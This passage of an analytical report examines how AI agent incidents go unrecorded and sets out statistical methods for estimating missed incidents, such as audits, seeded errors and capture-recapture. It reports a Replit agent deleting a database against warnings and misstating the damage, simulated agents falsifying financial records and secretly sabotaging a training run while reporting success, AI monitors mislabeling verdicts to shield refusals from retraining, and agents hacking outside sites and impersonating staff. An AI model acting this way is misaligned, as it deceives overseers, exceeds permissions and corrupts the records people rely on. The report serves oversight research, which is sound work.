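Specific questions worked better with Opus 4.7. When Anthropic asked whether the model had authorisation to access the company's system, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that the authorisation did not cover one. Similarly, a clerk who asks the office agent "Did you delete the right file?" may learn less than one who asks for the customer number of the deleted file and for every customer the search returned. These results come from replays of a few unusual transcripts, so they can guide the wording of questions but do not show how honest agents are after an ordinary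 mistake.

### The Replit deletion

In a case from real use in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database and then gave its user a false account of the damage. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and the agent deleted it despite eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. The agent claimed that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin was able to recover the data.

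SaaStr calls this a lie and an attempt at concealment, but also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The evidence does not show which explanation is correct. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion itself.

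The agent's false claim made the damage look worse than it was. If Lemkin had believed it and given up, an incident database would have listed a permanent data loss. An agent's account can therefore make an incident seem more or less severe than it was. But users have more reason to check an exaggerated loss than a false assurance that everything is fine, which encourages them to stop looking.

The agent also said that it had "panicked", an explanation quoted by SFist (2025) and other news outlets. The agent gave this explanation when asked a question, and nobody has established that anything like panic led to the deletion. SaaStr's account gives causes that are easier to verify. The development and live versions of the app shared one database, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze on changes. Replit responded by separating the databases and giving the agent access to the documentation.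 An incident record with only the agent's explanation would have been much less useful for preventing another deletion.

### Altered records in simulated workplaces

Researchers can observe deliberate changes to records more closely in simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, tested models from six companies in jobs at fictional workplaces. An AI auditor ran the scenarios and played the models' coworkers, and another AI model judged the outcomes. Each model went through each scenario 20 times.

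In one scenario, the founder of a failing company asks the agent to tidy its financial files. They include a $35,000 payment to the founder that the investors don't know about. In the run that the study describes in most detail, GPT-5.5 replaced the entry with a "generic wind-down reserve line". It later refused to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the directors had approved the payment. The number of runs in which a model tampered with lasting records varied widely:

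| Model | Runs with tampering, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 | 17 each |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash | 13 each |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 each |

These records were about a person's conduct, and that person asked for the changes. The result still matters for AI incidents because an office manager who wanted to hide the loss of a customer's file could make a similar request.

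In another scenario, the agent misreports its own actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro works in a fictional laboratory that plans to train certain features out of another model. The project lead has overruled the agent's objection. In the run that the study describes at length, the agent secretly replaces the file that controls the removal with one full of zeros, so the training removes nothing. It then reports that the job "COMPLETED successfully". The job did finish without a technical error, but the agent doesn't mention that it replaced the file.

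Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of its 20 runs and openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Twenty runs are too few to rule out rare secret interference, since a model that interfered secretly in 14% of runs would have about a 5% chance of not doing so in any of the 20.

In the main example, the agent admitted the replacement during a final release check, when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved file and whether the summary omitted any local changes. A company could ask such questions after every important task, so that disclosure would not depend on someone becoming suspicious. This would take little effort, but the company would still need evidence that the agent cannot edit. In another run, Gemini also fabricated the test scores, and the lead discovered the deception only by comparing the model files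 byte by byte.

Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce striking failures and refined them against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro in the laboratory case. The rates are therefore unsuitable for ranking models or predicting behaviour in real offices. In 12 of the 20 laboratory runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

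### Monitors that change their verdicts

An AI monitor can also distort the record of another system's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, for example because the work supported mass surveillance. The judges had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was "non-compliant" for all 18. Each judge gave 90 verdicts under each set of instructions it was given.

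The researchers varied what the judges read about how their labels would be used. When the instructions said the developer would use transcripts labeled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its verdicts. Its error rate fell to 27.8% when the instructions mentioned no consequence, and to 16.7% when they attached the consequence to the label "compliant" instead. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence cut the error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same throughout. Some of the judges' written reasoning explicitly mentioned wanting to protect the refusals from being trained away.

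Judges from four other companies made errors in 1.1% to 14.4% of verdicts under the original instructions. This doesn't show that they are more reliable in general, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider right. Other judges' verdicts might be biased on other subjects.

A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, but the judge then returned no usable label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it refused to give one. Refusal is better than a wrong label if the company counts the refusals and has people review those transcripts. If the company drops them, the record loses the cases on which the judge had a strong view. In a separate test that used the original definition and let judges formally decline, several Claude judges still gave wrong labels, from 4.4% of verdicts for Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6.

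If the same effect occurs in real monitoring, two companies could run the same monitor on the same transcripts and get different incident counts because they told it different things about how they would use its findings. Not telling the monitor how its findings will be used should help, although Mythos Preview still made many errors without that information. The experiment gives only limited reason to doubt Claude's review of Anthropic's old logs, because that review looked for attacks on outside systems, and a Claude judge has no obvious ethical reason to protect such attacks.

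### From tests to ordinary use

Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts from the test that led to the Hugging Face attack and found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of them to satisfy an automated scorer. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning, so monitors may also have less reasoning to read in future.

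None of these findings measures how often agents distort incident records in ordinary use. The Replit deletion is a single case, known because Lemkin posted about it. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its hacking tests is unlikely to arise in everyday work, but says it does not know how often deployed models face the conditions that produced it, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation. Yang and colleagues' study of misleading coding reports is the closest evidence from real use, but it does not show how many of those reports kept an incident out of a record.

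Anthropic's training data offer another rough comparison. An AI classifier looked for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then acted against it. It flagged 1.7% to 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes, depending on the stage of training. In about a tenth of the flagged episodes, or roughly two to four in every thousand of all episodes, the model had explained away a failure, for example by dismissing a failed test as an unrelated fluke.

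If an office agent did this at the same rate, a million sessions would include 2,000 to 4,000 such explanations. But training tasks differ from office work, and some had flaws that made the intended solution impossible. The classifier may also miss cases where the model's reasoning is persuasive, as the offline monitor did with Mythos 5.

### Training models to report their own faults

Developers can also try to make models more candid, which would raise the detection probability. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method that trains a model to write a "confession" after its main answer, reporting whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it.

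OpenAI tested whether a version of GPT-5 Thinking would confess to breaking its instructions, using tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a percentage of all cases, including those with no violation, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. The model confessed to about 91% of its violations if it misbehaved in half of all cases, but to only 56% if it misbehaved in one case out of ten. Anyone who wants to use confessions to estimate how many incidents a record misses needs the confession rate among violations alone, for each kind of violation.

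Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, and the tests were constructed, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use. A model also cannot confess to a mistake it has not recognised. An office agent that never noticed the second Maria Jansen could honestly report that it had followed every instruction. Mythos 5 might have done the same after its attack if it had convinced itself that the internet was simulated. Confessions are probably most useful for shortcuts the model knows it took. A version trained to confess could also have more recorded incidents than its predecessor without causing more.

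Anthropic's newer models offer some further evidence that candour can improve. When shown the Mythos 5 transcript just after the decision to publish the package, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 said the reasoning was biased at or near 100% of the time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5 itself. However, the newer models were commenting on another model's actions and might be less frank about their own.

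Some of Anthropic's training rewards a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible, rather than working around the obstacle. An agent that can accept failure has less reason to present unfinished work as complete, although this is not training in self-reporting. Of two models that shared the first part of their training, the one trained more heavily to accept failure scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and the other, the final Mythos 5, scored 4.1. An AI grader assigned the scores in simulated scenarios.

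Anthropic had also trained an early version of Mythos 5 with a few such tasks. It instead released a version trained without them, which had learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions, because employees found it much more usable. Tests at the time showed only a slight decline in alignment, but the company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. The two versions differed in more than one way, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the penalty for questions. But a clerk who knows of only one Maria Jansen may think the question "Which Maria Jansen do you mean?" is unnecessary, and an agent that learns not to ask it removes a chance to catch the error.

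## Methods for estimating the incidents a record misses

A company whose agent can mislead both its users and its monitors needs to estimate the incidents they missed. Every method for doing this compares the incident record with something else, such as a random sample, a set of planted errors or a record that someone else keeps.

### Random audits

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task. In a random audit, auditors select runs at random from the full list and examine each one, whether or not a monitor flagged it. If they find k incidents in n runs, the estimated rate is k/n, and multiplying this by the total number of runs estimates the total number of incidents.

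If a fraction p of runs contain an incident, auditors need to sample about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of including at least one, which is a rearrangement of the rule of three. Estimating the rate takes a larger sample. If the sample contains k incidents, the margin of error is about 1.96/√k as a share of the estimate, so a margin of ±50% requires about 15 incidents.

| Incident rate | Runs for a 95% chance of finding one | Runs to estimate the rate within 50% |
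|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 million |

At ten minutes a run, 30,000 runs would occupy one person for nearly three years. To compare two versions, auditors need about 23,500 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one incident per thousand runs to two.

Combining an audit with a monitor's flags makes better use of the auditors' time. Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a million runs, and people confirm 200 incidents among them. Auditors then examine a random 5,000 of the 990,000 unflagged runs and find five more incidents. Each of the five represents 198 runs, so the monitor missed about 990 incidents and caught 200 of roughly 1,190, or 17%. Because this estimate rests on only five incidents, a catch rate anywhere from 8% to 38% is plausible. If the auditors had found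 none, there could still have been almost 600 incidents among the unflagged runs.

Incidents also cluster in particular tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times in 2026, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. If the 122 runs had belonged to a much larger pool, a small random sample of that pool would probably have missed all ten, but auditors who drew 20 runs from every challenge would have had an 85% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling by test environment also makes sense, because ComplexDiscovery reports that one company, Irregular, operated the environments behind incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed.

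An audit depends on a complete list of runs and on auditors being able to recognise an incident. Auditors who read only the transcript may accept the agent's explanation, as Anthropic's monitor did, so those auditing the office agent should also check the customer files.

False alarms can outnumber real incidents. If one run in 10,000 contains an incident and auditors wrongly fault one in 1,000, a sample of 30,000 runs contains about three real incidents and produces about 30 false alarms, so a second person has to check each finding. AI readers could reduce the work. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack often found them unreliable, but AI may be good enough to select runs for people to examine, provided people also examine some of the runs it passed.

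### Seeded incidents

Testers can plant known incidents in the data and count how many the usual process catches. The people and programs that look for incidents must not have information about which ones are planted. If they catch 45 of 50 planted incidents, the estimated detection probability is 90%.

Fifty seeds are a small sample, so the estimate needs an interval. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

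(c + z²/2n ± z√(c(1 − c)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where c is the share caught, n is the number of seeds, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 45 of 50, it runs from about 79% to 96%. The simpler textbook formula fails when the share is close to 100%. If the process caught all 50 seeds, that formula would give an interval with no width at all, while the Wilson interval would run from 93% to 100%.

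If the same process recorded 120 real incidents, dividing by 0.9 suggests that about 133 happened, and the ends of the interval give roughly 125 to 153. These figures apply only if real incidents are as easy to catch as the seeds. If the testers planted obvious mistakes and the process catches only 30% of real incidents, the true total is 400.

Seeded incidents are more realistic if the agent produces them. In a copy of the broker's system, testers could create two customers called Maria Jansen, give the agent an ambiguous instruction, and keep the runs in which it deletes the wrong file. The clerk and the monitor would then see the agent's own summary and reasoning, which might mislead them. The testers would have to repeat this for every new version.

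However, agents may behave differently in staged runs. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 attack scenario, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Such runs might be easier or harder for a monitor to judge than real incidents. Testers can avoid staging by replaying transcripts of real incidents, as Anthropic did with three of its own incidents, but a detection rate based on known incidents is probably too high.

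A seeding result also covers only the runs that the monitor reads. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI concludes that monitors of the agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Those monitors were not running during the tests. If a monitor catches 90% of seeded incidents in the runs it reads, and it reads 80% of runs, the overall probability of detecting an incident is 72%, assuming that incidents are equally common in the runs it doesn't read.

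### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. The same reasoning works for incidents when two channels detect them separately.

Suppose a monitor finds 60 incidents, users complain about 40, and 24 are on both lists. The monitor found 24 of the 40 incidents that users complained about, or 60%. If it found 60% of all incidents, the total is 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. In general, if N incidents happen and the channels detect fractions a and b of them independently, the lists should contain N × a and N × b incidents, with N × a × b on both. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap leaves N:

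60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100

The two lists together contain 76 different incidents, so an estimated 24 are missing from both. A version of the formula that corrects for small numbers gives a total of 99, with a 95% interval of about 81 to 117. That interval accounts for chance but not for violations of the assumptions, which can cause much larger errors.

| Situation | Monitor | Complaints | On both lists | Estimate | True total |
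|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The channels are independent | 60 | 40 | 24 | 100 | 100 |
| Another 100 incidents are invisible to both | 60 | 40 | 24 | 100 | 200 |
| Half of the incidents are conspicuous to both | 55 | 45 | 37 | 67 | 100 |
| Staff repair most flagged incidents before users notice | 60 | 20 | 4 | 300 | 100 |
| Staff fail to match six incidents that are on both lists | 60 | 40 | 18 | 133 | 100 |

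Invisible incidents are the most serious problem for AI agents. If the user accepts an agent's summary and the monitor doesn't flag its reasoning, the incident appears on neither list, and both lists are the same as if it had never happened. If more of a new version's mistakes went unrecorded in this way, the estimate would fall even if the harm did not. The third row shows a milder form of the same problem, in which conspicuous incidents tend to reach both lists, making the overlap large and the estimate too low.

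Matching the lists is also difficult because they can describe the same incident in different terms. A user might complain that "Mrs Jansen's documents are gone", while the monitor's entry refers to a delete command and a record number. If no one connects the two reports, the incident is counted twice and the estimated total rises.

A random audit can test the estimate. If 100 incidents happened, the two lists contain 76% of them, so about 15 of every 20 incidents that the audit finds should already be on a list, compared with about eight if 200 happened. The auditors need a better way to recognise incidents than the users and the monitor had, or they will also miss the incidents that neither could recognise.

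### Records the agent cannot write to

Mail gateways, banks and websites keep their own logs of what an agent does. An investigator can list the outside systems the agent can reach, collect their logs, and match each entry to an action in the transcript and to an instruction that authorised it. Entries with no match need an explanation.

AISI's security team discovered the agents' unsanctioned activity through unusual data transfers leaving AISI's research systems. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, then catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions. The transfers would have looked just as unusual even if every agent had reported that it was running a routine test.

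Payment firms could supply similar evidence. During its attack, Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment processors, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to register an email address. A processor that logs failed attempts to use credentials would have a record of them even if the developer had deleted the transcript.

The operator of an affected website has different evidence from the people who ran the agent. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff. The events happened during an outside alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI reports that the agents accessed no private data. A site's logs are good evidence for that claim because they can record what the server sent back, but the operator cannot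 tell from them why the agents acted, as in the Hugging Face attack.

When each side of an incident has its own account, comparing the two can show what each side missed. For example, the evaluator's review missed any attempt that appears only in a website's logs, and the website's detection missed any attempt that appears only on the evaluator's list. The comparison is informative only if each side compiles its list before seeing the other's.

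Outsiders can sometimes find incidents without help from either side. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats, which agents had used to get around limits on their internet access. The paper reports tens of thousands of queries that apparently came from agents, and three attempts to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government health agency. The agents were doing ordinary data retrieval and tried exploits after normal requests failed. The activity went back to at least 6 March, two months before any previously reported incident of this kind.

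Cable and colleagues acknowledge that these records are incomplete, because private scans don't appear in them and agents may have succeeded by other routes. The lack of a successful attack in the data is therefore weak evidence that there was none. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added data from a Portuguese web archive and described two more failed attempts, against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archives. GovAI observes that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

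Outside logs can be wrong about who acted. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and made some edits under an administrator's name with a Latin letter replaced by an identical-looking Cyrillic one. Anyone counting incidents by account name would have attributed those edits to a person. Cable and colleagues linked two of their three hacking attempts to OpenAI's agents by comparing targets, tactics and timing, which is reasonable evidence but weaker than an identifier attached to each request. *Wikipedia traces AI agents, and the web learns to see them* (Linford, 2026) reports that Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, has likewise said it believes OpenAI operated agents that edited its wikis.

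An independent log may also record an event without any sign that it was a mistake. To find the wrongful deletion of Maria Jansen's file among the intended deletions, the investigator needs a separate list of customers who closed their accounts. A slightly wrong premium would show up only if the investigator recalculated it from the policy documents.

### Active surveillance with exposure data

A regulator could search for harm across many users of an agent, as the FDA does for drugs with Sentinel. It would first choose a harm that leaves a trace and write a query to find that trace. For wrongly deleted files, the query might select files that an agent deleted and a person restored or re-created within 30 days. Every insurance broker that uses the agent would run the query on its own systems and return only two totals for each version of the agent, the number of files it deleted and the number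 of those that match the query.

Suppose the brokers report 200,000 deletions by the old version, of which 60 match, and 50,000 by the new version, of which 30 match. The rate has doubled from three to six matches per 10,000 deletions, even though the number of matches has halved. If the regulator publishes both totals, others can check the calculation and compare products. Deletions are also a fairer denominator than sessions.

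The method assumes that the query finds the same share of mistakes for each version. The query misses files that nobody has asked for yet and files that the agent restores under its own account. A version that got better at restoring files would therefore appear to delete fewer by mistake. The query also counts deletions that were correct when the agent made them, for example when a customer closes an account and then changes their mind. Reading a random sample of matches would make it possible to correct for these, but finding the missed mistakes requires auditing deletions that did not match. Insurance claims could provide another check on losses large enough to claim for.

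### Outside investigators with direct access

Each of these methods depends on choices that a company could make in its own favour, such as which runs go on the list or how obvious the seeds are. Outside investigators with direct access could make those choices instead, drawing the audit sample from the raw logs and planting seeds without telling the monitoring team.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence cannot be public because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to see it and publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs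 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Redaction can remove much of the evidence behind a published conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Incident data may contain fewer trade secrets than research plans do, but if an investigator published an estimated detection rate under the same terms, readers might be unable to check the sample behind it.

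A separate agreement covers Anthropic's four break-ins. It gives METR eight weeks of access, with a possible extension, to transcripts from within and outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. The transcripts from outside that period are valuable because an investigator who sees only known incidents cannot estimate how many others there were.

OpenAI set narrower limits on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to METR (2026), the company limited the period to 26 June to 13 July 2026 and excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure. The activity that Cable and colleagues traced to March was outside that period. Findings from those 18 days could not support an estimate for the spring, however good the investigators' access was.

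In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo has six people at the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists among its questions whether models subvert controls during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The second question concerns the probability of detecting one particularly serious kind of incident. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*), so its work concerns the quality of tests more than the number of incidents in use.

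Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its access, which might prevent a definite finding.

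Apollo could raise this publicly because its agreement allows it to explain the conditions and limits of its work. That right is worth having in every such agreement. An assessor learns much more from finding no incidents in all the logs than from finding none in a selection, but readers can't tell which it did unless the report describes its access.

### Privacy and cost

Random audits intrude on privacy more than investigations of complaints do, because most of the sessions that auditors read went well and the people in them have no reason to expect anyone to read them. For example, an insurance broker's files may contain medical details. Someone who values privacy could reasonably object that a few missing incident reports do less harm than routine inspection of everyone's files.

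A well-designed audit exposes relatively few people, since a sample of 5,000 from a million sessions leaves 99.5% of them unread. The broker's own staff, who may already see the files, could read the sample and send the supplier only the totals. However, they would need training and might be reluctant to report embarrassing mistakes.

Other protections can damage the estimate. If only consenting customers take part, the sample may leave out the businesses with the most sensitive work. If software replaces each person's name with a different code, an auditor can no longer see that the mistake happened because two people were both called Maria Jansen. Some customers, such as clinics and law firms, will have good reasons to refuse any outside reading. The supplier should then report their sessions as unaudited and not assume that they resemble the audited ones.

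The cost objection is strongest for small companies. A small supplier of office software could not pay $250,000 to audit 30,000 runs, which is the cost at ten minutes per run and $50 an hour. It also could not pay for an investigation like METR's into the Hugging Face attack, a single event that was already known. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI for that investigation.

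A small audit is still useful. Three hundred runs with no incidents rule out a rate much above 1% with 95% confidence, and they take about 50 hours. A supplier can concentrate on actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and permanent deletions. Suppliers that build on the same model can share the cost of seeds.

Spending more on an audit is easier to justify for systems that can do great damage quickly. Srivastava and Sah argue that oversight costing $1 million to $5 million a year is easily worthwhile when potential losses are as large as those of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a software error. Their argument is about controls that stop a failure in progress. An audit finds failures afterwards, so it is worth less per dollar unless the company acts on what it learns. A company that decides it cannot afford an audit can still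 report its incident count, but it should describe its detection probability as unknown.

### What to request with an incident count

A regulator that receives an incident count should ask for the following as well:

- Exposure, by version and type of task. For the office agent, this would include the number of files each version deleted.
- The share of runs that monitoring covered, and which runs it left out.
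- Estimated detection by severity, with an interval. A company may notice nearly every lost database and hardly any wrong premiums.
- Changes in search effort since the previous count, including new monitors, searches of old logs, and reports from outside researchers.
- How the company made the estimate: the method, the number of runs or seeds, who chose them, and any limits on what investigators could see or publish.
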